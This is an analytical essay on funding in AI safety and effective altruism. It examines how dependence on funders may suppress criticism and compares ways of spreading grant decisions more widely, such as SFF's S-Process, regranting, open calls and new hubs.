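Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published their criticism under their own names. Their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk* argued that a "techno-utopian" approach dominated the study of existential risk and that the field needed more diverse and democratic judgement. They reported losing "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in disputes over whether to release it and how funders might react. More than 20 people reviewed the paper, about half of whom Cremer and Kemp had sought out as likely sceptics, and the released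 version was the 28th.

Cremer wrote that some senior scholars had tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. She added that she and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified. Several funders publicly said it was not. One grantmaker promised that the paper would not count against her and Kemp or their institutions, and someone from Open Philanthropy said that whoever had warned them did not speak for the organization. Will MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, offered to help find money for similar criticism.

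The episode therefore shows how colleagues can discourage criticism on a funder's behalf without the funder asking or even knowing. It does not show a funder punishing anyone. Colleagues have their own reason to discourage criticism, because they could also lose their jobs if a grant is lost. Gaensbauer (2022), in *The Culture of Fear in Effective Altruism Is Much Worse*, was less shocked by the pressure on Cremer and Kemp than by how much it surprised the movement's leaders and grantmakers. Funders who do not know that people fear them have little reason to address that fear.

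Some of the resistance may have been ordinary academic disagreement. Weak arguments in the paper would explain harsh reviews, though not the private warnings about money. One commenter thought the paper covered too much and often asserted its case without arguing for it. Cremer replied that it needed to be broad, and she had already complained that reviewers demanded far more proof from it than from orthodox work.

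The episode is also better evidence about dependence on funders than about Bay Area social life. *Doing EA Better* reports that the dispute caused conflict through much of 2021 at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which is in Cambridge, England. A funder in San Francisco could apparently affect what people in Cambridge dared to publish, even though they did not live or work together.

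### The burner account post

*Why People Use Burner Accounts*, posted from an anonymous "burner" account on 8 February 2023, alleged that the Bay Area had an "inner circle" of funders and grantees whose members could often get money just by asking, sometimes to cover what they had already spent. The author worked for an organisation that Open Philanthropy funded and feared that it could lose that funding if the author questioned a grant by email.

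The main example was Future Forum, a four-day conference in August 2022. According to the post, complaints from neighbours forced the conference out of a group house, an expensive replacement venue put the organisers into debt, and Open Philanthropy then bailed them out. The author suggested that the organisers' good relationship with the funder might explain the bailout, but acknowledged that they could not verify this.

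The lead organiser replied that Future Forum had received three grants, and that the approval emails had arrived on 28 February, 5 July and 18 July 2022. The conference began on 4 August, 17 days after the last approval. The organiser also said they had used the official application forms, set money aside for emergencies and never gone into debt. The head of an organisation that helped run the event confirmed that nobody had applied for money retroactively. The author then retracted the passage.

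The organisers had an interest in denying the story, but their account was precise and Open Philanthropy could easily have contradicted it. The author had relied on what volunteers said. Much of the story was true, including the complaints, the change of venue and the last-minute help from staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Only the claim about money, on which the accusation depended, was false. Before the correction, several readers had begun debating whether the bailout was wise, and some defended it.

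The post's other claims need separate judgements.

| Claim | What readers could establish |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy bailed out Future Forum after the event | The author withdrew it |
| An incident suggested that organisers kept a blacklist | The author removed it on request |
| The Atlas Fellowship, a programme based at Constellation, got $1.8m during a funding pause | Nobody disputed the grant, but the pause covered only "most" new commitments |
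| Redwood got $10.7m while one of its leaders was married to a senior Open Philanthropy grantmaker | A commenter called the marriage well known, but the grant page named no investigator |
| Well-connected grantees overspent by thousands of dollars and asked funders to pay | The author gave no names or dates, so nobody could check |
| Open Philanthropy rejected a scholarship applicant as not "truth-seeking enough" | The author reported a friend's experience and showed no document |

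The claim about Redwood identified a real conflict of interest, which disclosure and recusal rules should cover, but it did not show that the spouse had influenced the grant. A commenter thought such influence unlikely because two other people handled AI safety grants. The question in the post was whether a grantmaker could judge an application freely when a senior colleague was married to one of the applicant's leaders. Outsiders could not answer it without knowing who reported to whom and who approved the grant.

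Retroactive funding was also less suspicious than the post assumed. A commenter speaking for the Long-Term Future Fund encouraged anyone whose project unexpectedly went over budget to apply for more. The commenter preferred to give projects enough to cover their costs in about 80% of cases and top up the rest, because giving everyone enough for 98% of cases would tie up money that most projects did not need. This policy is reasonable, but it helps people who know about it, because an organiser who expects a funder to cover an overrun can take risks that an outsider would avoid.

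Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants itself, so getting money without an application is not proof of favouritism. The allegation needed evidence that the funder's friends got money on easier terms than equally promising strangers. After the retraction, the post contained no example of this that readers could check.

Readers also could not tell how many people were behind such accusations, since five burner accounts reporting the same problem could belong to five witnesses or only one. The person who wrote this post had used another burner account in 2021 and declined to identify it, saying that the old post would add little. The forum's rules prohibited using several accounts to make one opinion look more common, but this is hard to enforce when nobody knows who the users are.

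### Evidence of retaliation

Several recent critics of Open Philanthropy, the main funder, have written or spoken under their own names. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he thought Open Philanthropy had badly misjudged how soon advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. He asked readers to correct his facts before he wrote the full criticism. Earlier that year, Oliver Habryka argued in the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* that Moskovitz's concern about public relations had stifled Open Philanthropy. The announcement *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* linked to the funder's response and invited people who disagreed to argue with Habryka on another episode.

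Both critics, Yudkowsky and Habryka, now evaluate projects for Lightcone Commons, which Moskovitz helps to fund. This is evidence against a general policy of excluding critics. But both men were already prominent, and Good Ventures had stopped supporting Habryka's organisation before the podcast. Green-Lowe also signed his criticism, but only after funders had turned down his organisation. All three had less to lose than a junior researcher whose grant is due for renewal.

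Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving has written that its staff have funded hundreds of people who disagree with them about fundamental premises, including whether AI poses a catastrophic risk. Habryka accepted that the staff tolerate criticism but guessed that the donors tolerate it less. Staff who tolerate disagreement about AI also may not tolerate being accused of favouring friends, which is more personal.

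Surveys have measured trust in effective altruism organizations more often than fear of criticizing them. Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results*, published in March 2024, found slightly lower trust in Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism than in December 2022, just after FTX collapsed. It also found that 46% of respondents wanted the community to change more in response to the collapse, while 26% disagreed. These answers suggest discontent, but they do not show how many people hold back criticism, because people can distrust a funder and say so freely, or trust its staff and still not want to risk a grant.

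*How much pressure do you feel against externally expressing*, an informal poll, asked about pressure not to disagree publicly with one's manager or organisation. It followed a complaint by Saulius Šimčikas that managers at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had told him off for an email to Open Philanthropy in which he doubted that funders should pay for many researchers on wild animal welfare. An AI safety organisation could have the same problem. An employee's candid advice to a funder may reduce the employer's income, so the employer has a reason to object even if the funder wants the advice.

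The poll's author had publicly disagreed with their own organisation but felt only mild pressure and had no trouble renewing their contract. Because people chose whether to answer, the poll cannot show which experience is more common. Another informal survey, *What's your experience with elitism in EA*, has a similar weakness, and its author expected it to lean negative.

Participants in the 2023 discussion of burner accounts gave testimony on both sides. One had criticised 11 organisations, including Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, and thought the effect had been positive overall. Someone from Rethink Priorities said the organisation ignored applicants' forum history and relied mainly on test tasks. This is compatible with Šimčikas's account, because an employer can ignore what applicants write online and still object to what its staff tell a funder.

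Another participant had received tens of thousands of dollars from GiveWell for criticism, but still put little trust in leaders' promises not to punish dissent. A commenter explained that technical criticism, such as correcting a charity's calculations, can earn a prize, but that getting into office politics, such as by pointing out a conflict of interest, may make an enemy. If that is right, rewards for technical criticism are poor evidence of how someone who reported favouritism would be treated.

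An anonymous participant said that an influential senior figure had refused to support their project because of their opinions. The participant inferred that the reason was their criticism of senior people and organisations, but had never learned which opinions were unacceptable. Someone else reported that an applicant had lost a job opportunity after an organisation apparently learned from the applicant's public writing that they were not a longtermist. This person had heard only the applicant's side. Both accounts are plausible but cannot be checked.

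There was firmer evidence that the Centre for Effective Altruism had considered rating people by their views. It had drafted and then scrapped a scheme for scoring applicants to its conferences. According to an article quoted in the discussion, the scheme gave low scores to people working on global poverty or climate change and the highest scores to those working on AI or at effective altruist organisations. Value-alignment was apparently one of the criteria, but the article did not make clear whether the low scores were due to that or to the choice of cause.

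The number of burner accounts is a poor measure of retaliation, partly because many people also had reasons for anonymity unrelated to funders. Some worked outside the movement and worried about their employers, and others feared journalists. One commenter suspected that people exaggerated the danger of professional retaliation because it was a more respectable excuse than embarrassment. Another described an information cascade, in which people post anonymously because they hear that critics suffer, and others see the growing number of anonymous posts and conclude that critics must be suffering.

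Fear may not be the main obstacle. Several people replied to Gaensbauer's claim of a culture of fear by saying they had never encountered one. One reader thought apathy was much more common than hostility and just as damaging, because an organisation could ignore critics who did not share its outlook. A year later, after FTX collapsed, Gaensbauer claimed vindication. The collapse showed that leaders had missed or dismissed warnings, but not that fear was the reason.

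### Why public accusations mislead in both directions

Suppose 40 grantees have seen real favouritism, and 20 outsiders wrongly believe they have seen it too. Because the grantees depend on the funder, only 5% of them speak up, making two true accusations. The outsiders have less to lose, so half of them post anonymously, making ten false ones. Readers who check all 12 will find that most are wrong and may conclude that favouritism is rare, even though 38 grantees who saw it stayed silent.

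Requiring real names would probably discourage some false accusations, because an anonymous accuser loses little reputation by being wrong. But it might also silence the two grantees who told the truth. The Future Forum retraction is a good reason to doubt the same author's other second-hand stories, but it is little evidence of what people who are more frightened may have seen.

False accusations can also make funders more secretive. A comment on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* quotes a donor, apparently Moskovitz, who declined to explain specific decisions because critics used information as "additional attack surface area". The donor chose to be "less legible instead". This is understandable, but outsiders with less information will make more mistakes, which may lead to more unfair attacks.

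One participant in the 2023 discussion suggested that a trusted third party could confirm an anonymous critic's job or conference attendance under a confidentiality agreement, and another offered to do it. This would help readers tell whether five anonymous accounts belonged to five people or to one. A real insider can still repeat a false rumour, so it would not have prevented the Future Forum error, which was resolved only by the dates on the approval emails.

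A survey could also estimate how many grantees withhold criticism, without revealing which ones do. Each grantee would privately toss a coin, answer "yes" if it came up heads, and answer truthfully if it came up tails. Nobody could tell whether a particular "yes" was an admission or the result of the coin toss. If 120 of 200 grantees answered "yes", about 100 of those answers would come from heads. The other 20 would come from the roughly 100 people who answered truthfully, which suggests that about 20% of grantees had withheld criticism.

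The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 200 answers, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. Reducing it to five points would take nearly 1,500 answers, more than the estimated 1,100 people in the field. An ordinary anonymous survey of 200 people would have a margin of about six points, but the grantees most afraid of their funder might not answer it honestly.

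## Attempts to spread funding decisions more widely

Grantees have less to fear from any one funder when they can apply to others, and an applicant whom one funder misjudges can try another. Funders have tried to give applicants more chances by rotating evaluators, giving outsiders their own budgets to make grants from, and inviting applications from people they don't know. These measures help only to the extent that the new evaluators and grantmakers form their own judgments.

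### What independence is worth

Suppose five funders each reject a good project half the time. If they judge independently, the chance that all five reject it is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If they always reach the same decision, perhaps because they ask the same advisers, the chance is 50%, and the applicant gains nothing by applying to more than one.

Five partly independent funders can miss more good projects than two fully independent ones. If each funder rejects a good project half the time, and the five share a judgement on half of all projects but judge the other half independently, all five reject a good project about 27% of the time. Two fully independent funders would both reject it 25% of the time.

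Having more independent funders also lets more bad projects through. If each funder wrongly accepts a harmful project 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent funders accepts it is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because one overly optimistic funder is enough to make the mistake.

| | One shared judgement | One of five independent funders must agree | Two of the five must agree |
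|---|---|---|---|
| Good projects funded | 50% | 97% | 81% |
| Harmful projects funded | 5% | 23% | 2.3% |

With 100 good applications and 10 harmful ones, five funders who judge independently would support about 47 more good projects and 1.8 more harmful ones than funders who share a judgement. If money is plentiful, the independent funders do more good overall unless a harmful project does more than about 27 times as much harm as a good project does good. Few small research grants could do that much harm, but a clumsy political campaign or a biology project might. For those, funders could require two independent supporters, which in this example would still fund more good projects than a shared judgement, and fewer harmful ones.

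### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has the most elaborate method of keeping several judgements separate, called the S-Process. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been an SFF recommender four times, reported on the latest round in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026).

Applications go first to people SFF calls speculators, who each have a budget and can make quick grants. *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some* (2026), one applicant's account, puts their number at about 40. A speculator's grant is also the usual way into the main round. According to the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, more than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received one, though a recommender can occasionally admit an application without it.

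The recommenders then skim everything that got in and choose what to investigate. For each project they take seriously, they draw a curve showing how valuable another dollar would be at each level of funding. They discuss the projects and redraw their curves. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how far to trust each with more money. Software then works through the recommenders in turn, assigning each one's next dollars to the project where that person thinks they would do the most good. The donor can adjust the result.

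One enthusiastic recommender can therefore get a project a large grant even if the others think it worthless. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 grants and how much of each came from the Main, Freedom and Fairness panels. Only one panel contributed to 33 of them, and all three contributed to nine. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, got $667,000 although at least two recommenders wanted to oppose the grant publicly. A panel that contributed nothing did not necessarily dislike the project, since money from one recommender makes further money less useful. Even so, the figures suggest differences in judgement, and the procedure probably weakens the effect of a shared outlook.

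The Survival and Flourishing Fund has partly rotated its recommenders. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names six of that year's twelve recommenders. Three of the six returned to the same small panels in 2025. The other three, from the Main panel, did not return that year, although one of them, Scott Alexander, agreed to evaluate again in 2026. Ashkie, who helps organise the process, publicly invited suggestions for new recommenders for the 2026 round.

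The donor, Jaan Tallinn, also decides how much each judgement counts. SFF had expected the Freedom and Fairness panels, with three members each, to recommend $2–4 million apiece in 2025, but the Freedom panel ended up with $14.0 million and the Fairness panel with $1.8 million. The Fairness panel looks for work on discrimination, monopoly power and the needs of the world's majority, so it is probably the furthest from the network's usual concerns. Adding people with this different outlook moved little money, perhaps because they found fewer projects they liked or because Tallinn trusted their choices less.

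The S-Process also does not remove conflicts of interest. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who help run MIRI, were two of the six members of the Main panel in 2025, and MIRI received $1.6 million. All but $46,000 came from the Freedom panel, so they do not seem to have used their positions to direct much money to their own employer. But the Main panel supplied $1.2 million of the $1.3 million for Lightcone, which belongs to the same camp as MIRI. The announcement does not show which members wanted that grant or whether any recused themselves.

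Lack of time may do more than conflicts of interest to make recommenders rely on people they know. SFF asks recommenders for about 30 hours of work. Mowshowitz's 2026 round had more than 200 applications, which would allow less than nine minutes for each, though he regularly spent far more than 30 hours. Another recommender complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* about having one hour to glance at some 150 to 200 applications and score each from 0 to 4, or about 20 seconds apiece. Mowshowitz (2025) acknowledged in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that in earlier rounds "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable".

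Someone with 20 seconds will probably look for names they recognise. Mowshowitz had already evaluated many of the applicants in the 2026 round, which saved time but gave repeat applicants the same advantage that acquaintances had in the earlier statistical model. Outsiders do get some help. A recommender told the applicant who described the speculators that the proposal was too abstract, and the applicant revised it before the deadline.

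SFF also tries to reduce organisations' dependence on its own money. About 28% of the 2025 total came as matching pledges, which organisations can claim only by raising money elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, had to raise about $2.8 million to claim its full $696,000. SFF's software raised the evaluations of applicants who accepted such pledges. Matching brings in other donors' judgement, but the condition is easier to meet for organisations whose leaders already know rich people.

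### Regranting

In regranting, a funder gives several people budgets to grant at their own discretion. The FTX Future Fund tried this in 2022, but the programme ended when FTX collapsed that November, before anyone could learn much from the results. The collapse showed a limit of regranting, which had spread the decisions among many people but left all the grants dependent on one fortune.

Manifund still uses regrantors, who do much of the judging. This is partly how it made 234 grants in 2025 with staff equivalent to one full-time person. An applicant needs to convince only one regrantor and can get an answer within days. This design gives a central panel less power, but it relies on acquaintance more than any other, because a regrantor's main advantage is knowing people the central staff do not.

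Mowshowitz advised donors in 2025 to give where they have "local knowledge", and to be most excited about good work that large funders would find hard to recognise. A donor who knows that others passed over a project only because they had never heard of it doesn't have the usual worry about why it still lacks money.

This argument is strong if ten regrantors work in different cities or specialities, but weak if they share an office, because they would then know many of the same promising people and none of them would know someone outside their circle. Manifund's totals do not show which case is closer to the truth, but its public records would let someone count how many grantees were new to the field and how many each regrantor already knew.

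*Lightcone Commons*, Habryka's platform, adds a later check. If someone with a budget of this kind gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 allocated to that project in the next round refills the person's budget. People who correctly predict what the evaluators will like therefore get more money to grant, but this also discourages them from backing anything the evaluators would probably reject.

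### Open calls

The most informative results from an open call come from the Alignment Project, run by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff assessed every application and invited 101 full proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined these, and 60 received funding. The grantees include economists at Yale and MIT and researchers at Stanford who study how AI models learn.

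The institute's country count covers applicants, so it shows how widely the call reached but not which countries received money. Neither the institute's announcement nor SFF's gives the share of first-time grantees. SFF names its grantees every year, so an outsider could estimate SFF's share by comparing the lists. The 2025 list includes groups in Singapore, Oxford and Toronto.

Open calls create a great deal of work. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants in a programme that covers much more than AI. Some good ideas went unfunded because the evaluators could not study them in enough depth, and others because of complicated conflicts of interest. Spending an hour on each application would have taken one person about 16 weeks, a serious burden in a field already short of grantmakers.

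Coefficient Giving has used several open calls for applications. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) announced one for technical work, and Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* set the terms for another on AI governance, which took applications from anywhere in the world until January 2026. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call on biosecurity began with statements of at most 500 words, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*, and short forms like this make applying slightly easier for applicants the funder doesn't know.

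The most ambitious call is Project Tailwind, which seeks founders for new AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes grants ranging from $200,000 for a team still testing an idea to more than $200 million. Founders can work abroad and do not need a legal entity yet. Especially strong candidates can skip the written proposal and pitch in a short meeting. Software rejects submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or appear to be AI-generated, and staff do not expect to answer everyone.

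Tailwind makes it less necessary to know a grantmaker before applying, but applicants can still benefit from personal contacts in several ways. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* mentions talent scouts, a bounty for referring successful founders, and more direct outreach by staff. It also advises founders to speak first to people who may already be working on their idea, and to gather credible supporters. Someone in Berkeley could easily do much of this through local contacts. Scouts in Nairobi or Seoul could widen the search considerably, but scouts from the existing offices might mostly refer friends. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published who the scouts are, how many people have applied or where they live.

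Direct outreach can find people with careers outside the network. Coefficient Giving approved a $10 million grant in 12 days for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, to set up an institute encouraging leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. His reputation in mathematics gave the grantmakers evidence of his ability that did not depend on mutual friends, but an unknown graduate student would have no such reputation.

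Some grantmakers doubt that many good projects are waiting for an open call. Favaloro, who made grants for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that a staff shortage had limited these grants, but was also surprised by how few excellent, "shovel-ready" grants the team found when it looked for what it was missing. This observation deserves some weight because a funder short of projects has good reason to look hard. But people without money or encouragement seldom have a project ready to start. The team could also have overlooked the same projects again if it judged them by its usual standards.

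### Public reviews and averages

In July 2026, grantmaking.ai opened a $1 million round for projects that reduce existential risk from AI, with grants of $5,000 to $50,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441*. grantmaking.ai also runs a public database where people can review projects and donors can coordinate. The round could fund 20 to 200 projects, which matters to newcomers, but $1 million is about 0.05% of what the field expected to receive in 2026. No results appear to be public yet.

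The database should weaken one effect of the network by showing donors without contacts projects that would otherwise circulate only among friends. It is less likely to reveal what grantmakers tell one another about applicants' character, because few people will write under their own name that an applicant misled a former colleague, especially if they may need that applicant's goodwill later. Reviewers can also influence one another. If the first two reviews of a project are hostile, a third reader may not look closely. The site could reduce this influence by hiding earlier reviews from reviewers until they submit their own.

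Some critics want to go further and make funding more democratic, as Cremer and Kemp wanted for the study of existential risk. The objection is that a broad vote may choose worse projects, because many voters will know little about a specialised proposal and well-connected applicants can ask more friends to vote. Averaging scores can also leave an unusual idea ranked low even if one expert has good reason to rate it highly. If one evaluator gives a project 10 and nine give it 2, its average is 2.8, which ranks it below a project that all ten rate 3.

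SFF has run something close to a small test of averaging. Its software combines all the recommenders' curves with equal weight and treats the result as an additional recommender. In 2025, this average allocated $3.58 million to only 31 of the 88 listed projects, and 42% of the money went to three established organisations: FAR AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Tarbell Center. This fits the worry that averages favour applicants whom most evaluators already know and like. These grants may still have been better than those that depended on a single enthusiastic recommender, but nobody seems to have compared their results.

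### Hubs outside the Bay Area

New hubs could help researchers find colleagues and references without moving to Berkeley. SFF recommended $336,000 for the Singapore AI Safety Hub in 2025. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies, offers office space, computing and grants, typically of $30,000 to $100,000, in San Francisco and Berlin. A researcher in Warsaw can reach Berlin by train and does not need an American visa to work there.

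Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* gives strong priority to people who will work in person at one of its two hubs, and considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases. It therefore favours two cities instead of one, and still leaves out people who cannot move. Foresight states this preference openly and says much of the benefit comes from working alongside peers. The latest call closed on 31 October 2026 and reviews take about three months, so results are due in early 2027.

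A hub also gives funders local references, which can help capable people whom nobody in California knows. But if one director's opinion decides who gets a desk, and then who gets a grant, the hub may recreate the same problem on a smaller scale. Two or three hubs in a region, with different funders, would protect against this better than one.

### Governments and other foundations

Officials and staff of older foundations are less likely than new regrantors to belong to the network's social circle, but their money is not always separate from the network's. The £27 million available through Britain's Alignment Project includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the project's other partners include Anthropic and JueYan Zhang's fund. The AI Safety Fund has more than $10 million, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists four AI companies, three foundations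 and Tallinn among the fund's supporters. The reviewers for both programmes may be independent of the network, but a grantee that criticised the companies would be criticising some of its own funders.

Ten large American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, are more clearly separate from the Bay Area community. Their coalition, Humanity AI, plans to spend $500 million over five years and announced the first $18 million in May 2026 (Cummings, 2026, *Humanity AI's $500M Coalition Just Made Its First $18M Bet*). The full plan averages about $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

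The calculation for independent funders assumes that they would all consider the same project. Humanity AI might give a think tank working on AI and democracy a second chance at funding. But a mathematician who wants to prove theorems about AI systems' goals might fall outside its interests, and would then have no more independent funders than before. SFF's new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement bring in recommenders with other expertise, but they also do little for technical AI safety researchers.

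### Who should advise the new donors

By the second half of 2026, grantmakers were arguing about the employees of AI companies who would soon have fortunes to give away. Most of these employees were busy and had never run a foundation. Mowshowitz expected that, left to themselves, they would pick safe and familiar charities or give their money to bureaucratic organisations that "make correlated mistakes". He also expected some to be taken advantage of by people who wanted the money for other purposes.

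Habryka was concerned that donors often turn to relatives or old friends, who may be poor judges of projects. His platform lets donors read evaluators' reasoning and choose which ones to follow. They can also bring their own evaluators or pick projects themselves. Evaluators get 2% of the money that donors direct through them. No participant can block another's grant, which protects unusual projects but, by the arithmetic above, also gives harmful ones more chances to be funded.

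The platform makes donors' choices more visible, but donors with demanding jobs still save the most time by following a friend. Habryka estimated that a round takes a donor only two or three hours if they bring an evaluator they trust, compared with about 10 hours if they get to know unfamiliar evaluators and 50 if they choose projects directly. Habryka personally selects all the evaluators except those whom donors bring. Evaluators can see one another's rankings by default, so a confident early ranking could sway the others.

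One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked why Lightcone, which had often struggled to raise money for itself, should coordinate other people's giving. Its need for donations also creates a conflict of interest, because Tallinn has supported it and is one of the platform's largest donors. Habryka has a reason to choose evaluators whom such donors will like, even if he never thinks of it that way. However, donors who distrust his choices can bring in another evaluator, an option that applicants to an ordinary foundation don't have.

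Donors can instead use Coefficient Giving's research and recommendations, which Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS she and Moskovitz had always intended as shared infrastructure for other donors. Coefficient Giving has years of experience and far more staff than any rival, so a new donor could reasonably prefer its advice to that of a part-time evaluator. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also lists recommendations beyond what Tallinn would pay for, so that others could fund them. Both services save donors from repeating the same investigations, but donors who rely on them add money without adding a new judgement about what to fund.

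Mowshowitz suggested that new donors may fear they will no longer be able to have normal friendships and honest conversations once people know they are giving money away. He had the same worry about being an evaluator, although his work for SFF had not caused this problem. A donor could avoid some of it by having an adviser deal with applicants, but then the adviser's friendships would matter instead.

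Lightcone Commons could publish how much money follows each evaluator and how often the evaluators' rankings agree, without revealing anything about individual applicants. This would help show how many separate judgements its donors bring. Lightcone Commons was due to announce its first grants around 22 October 2026, but no results appear to be public yet.
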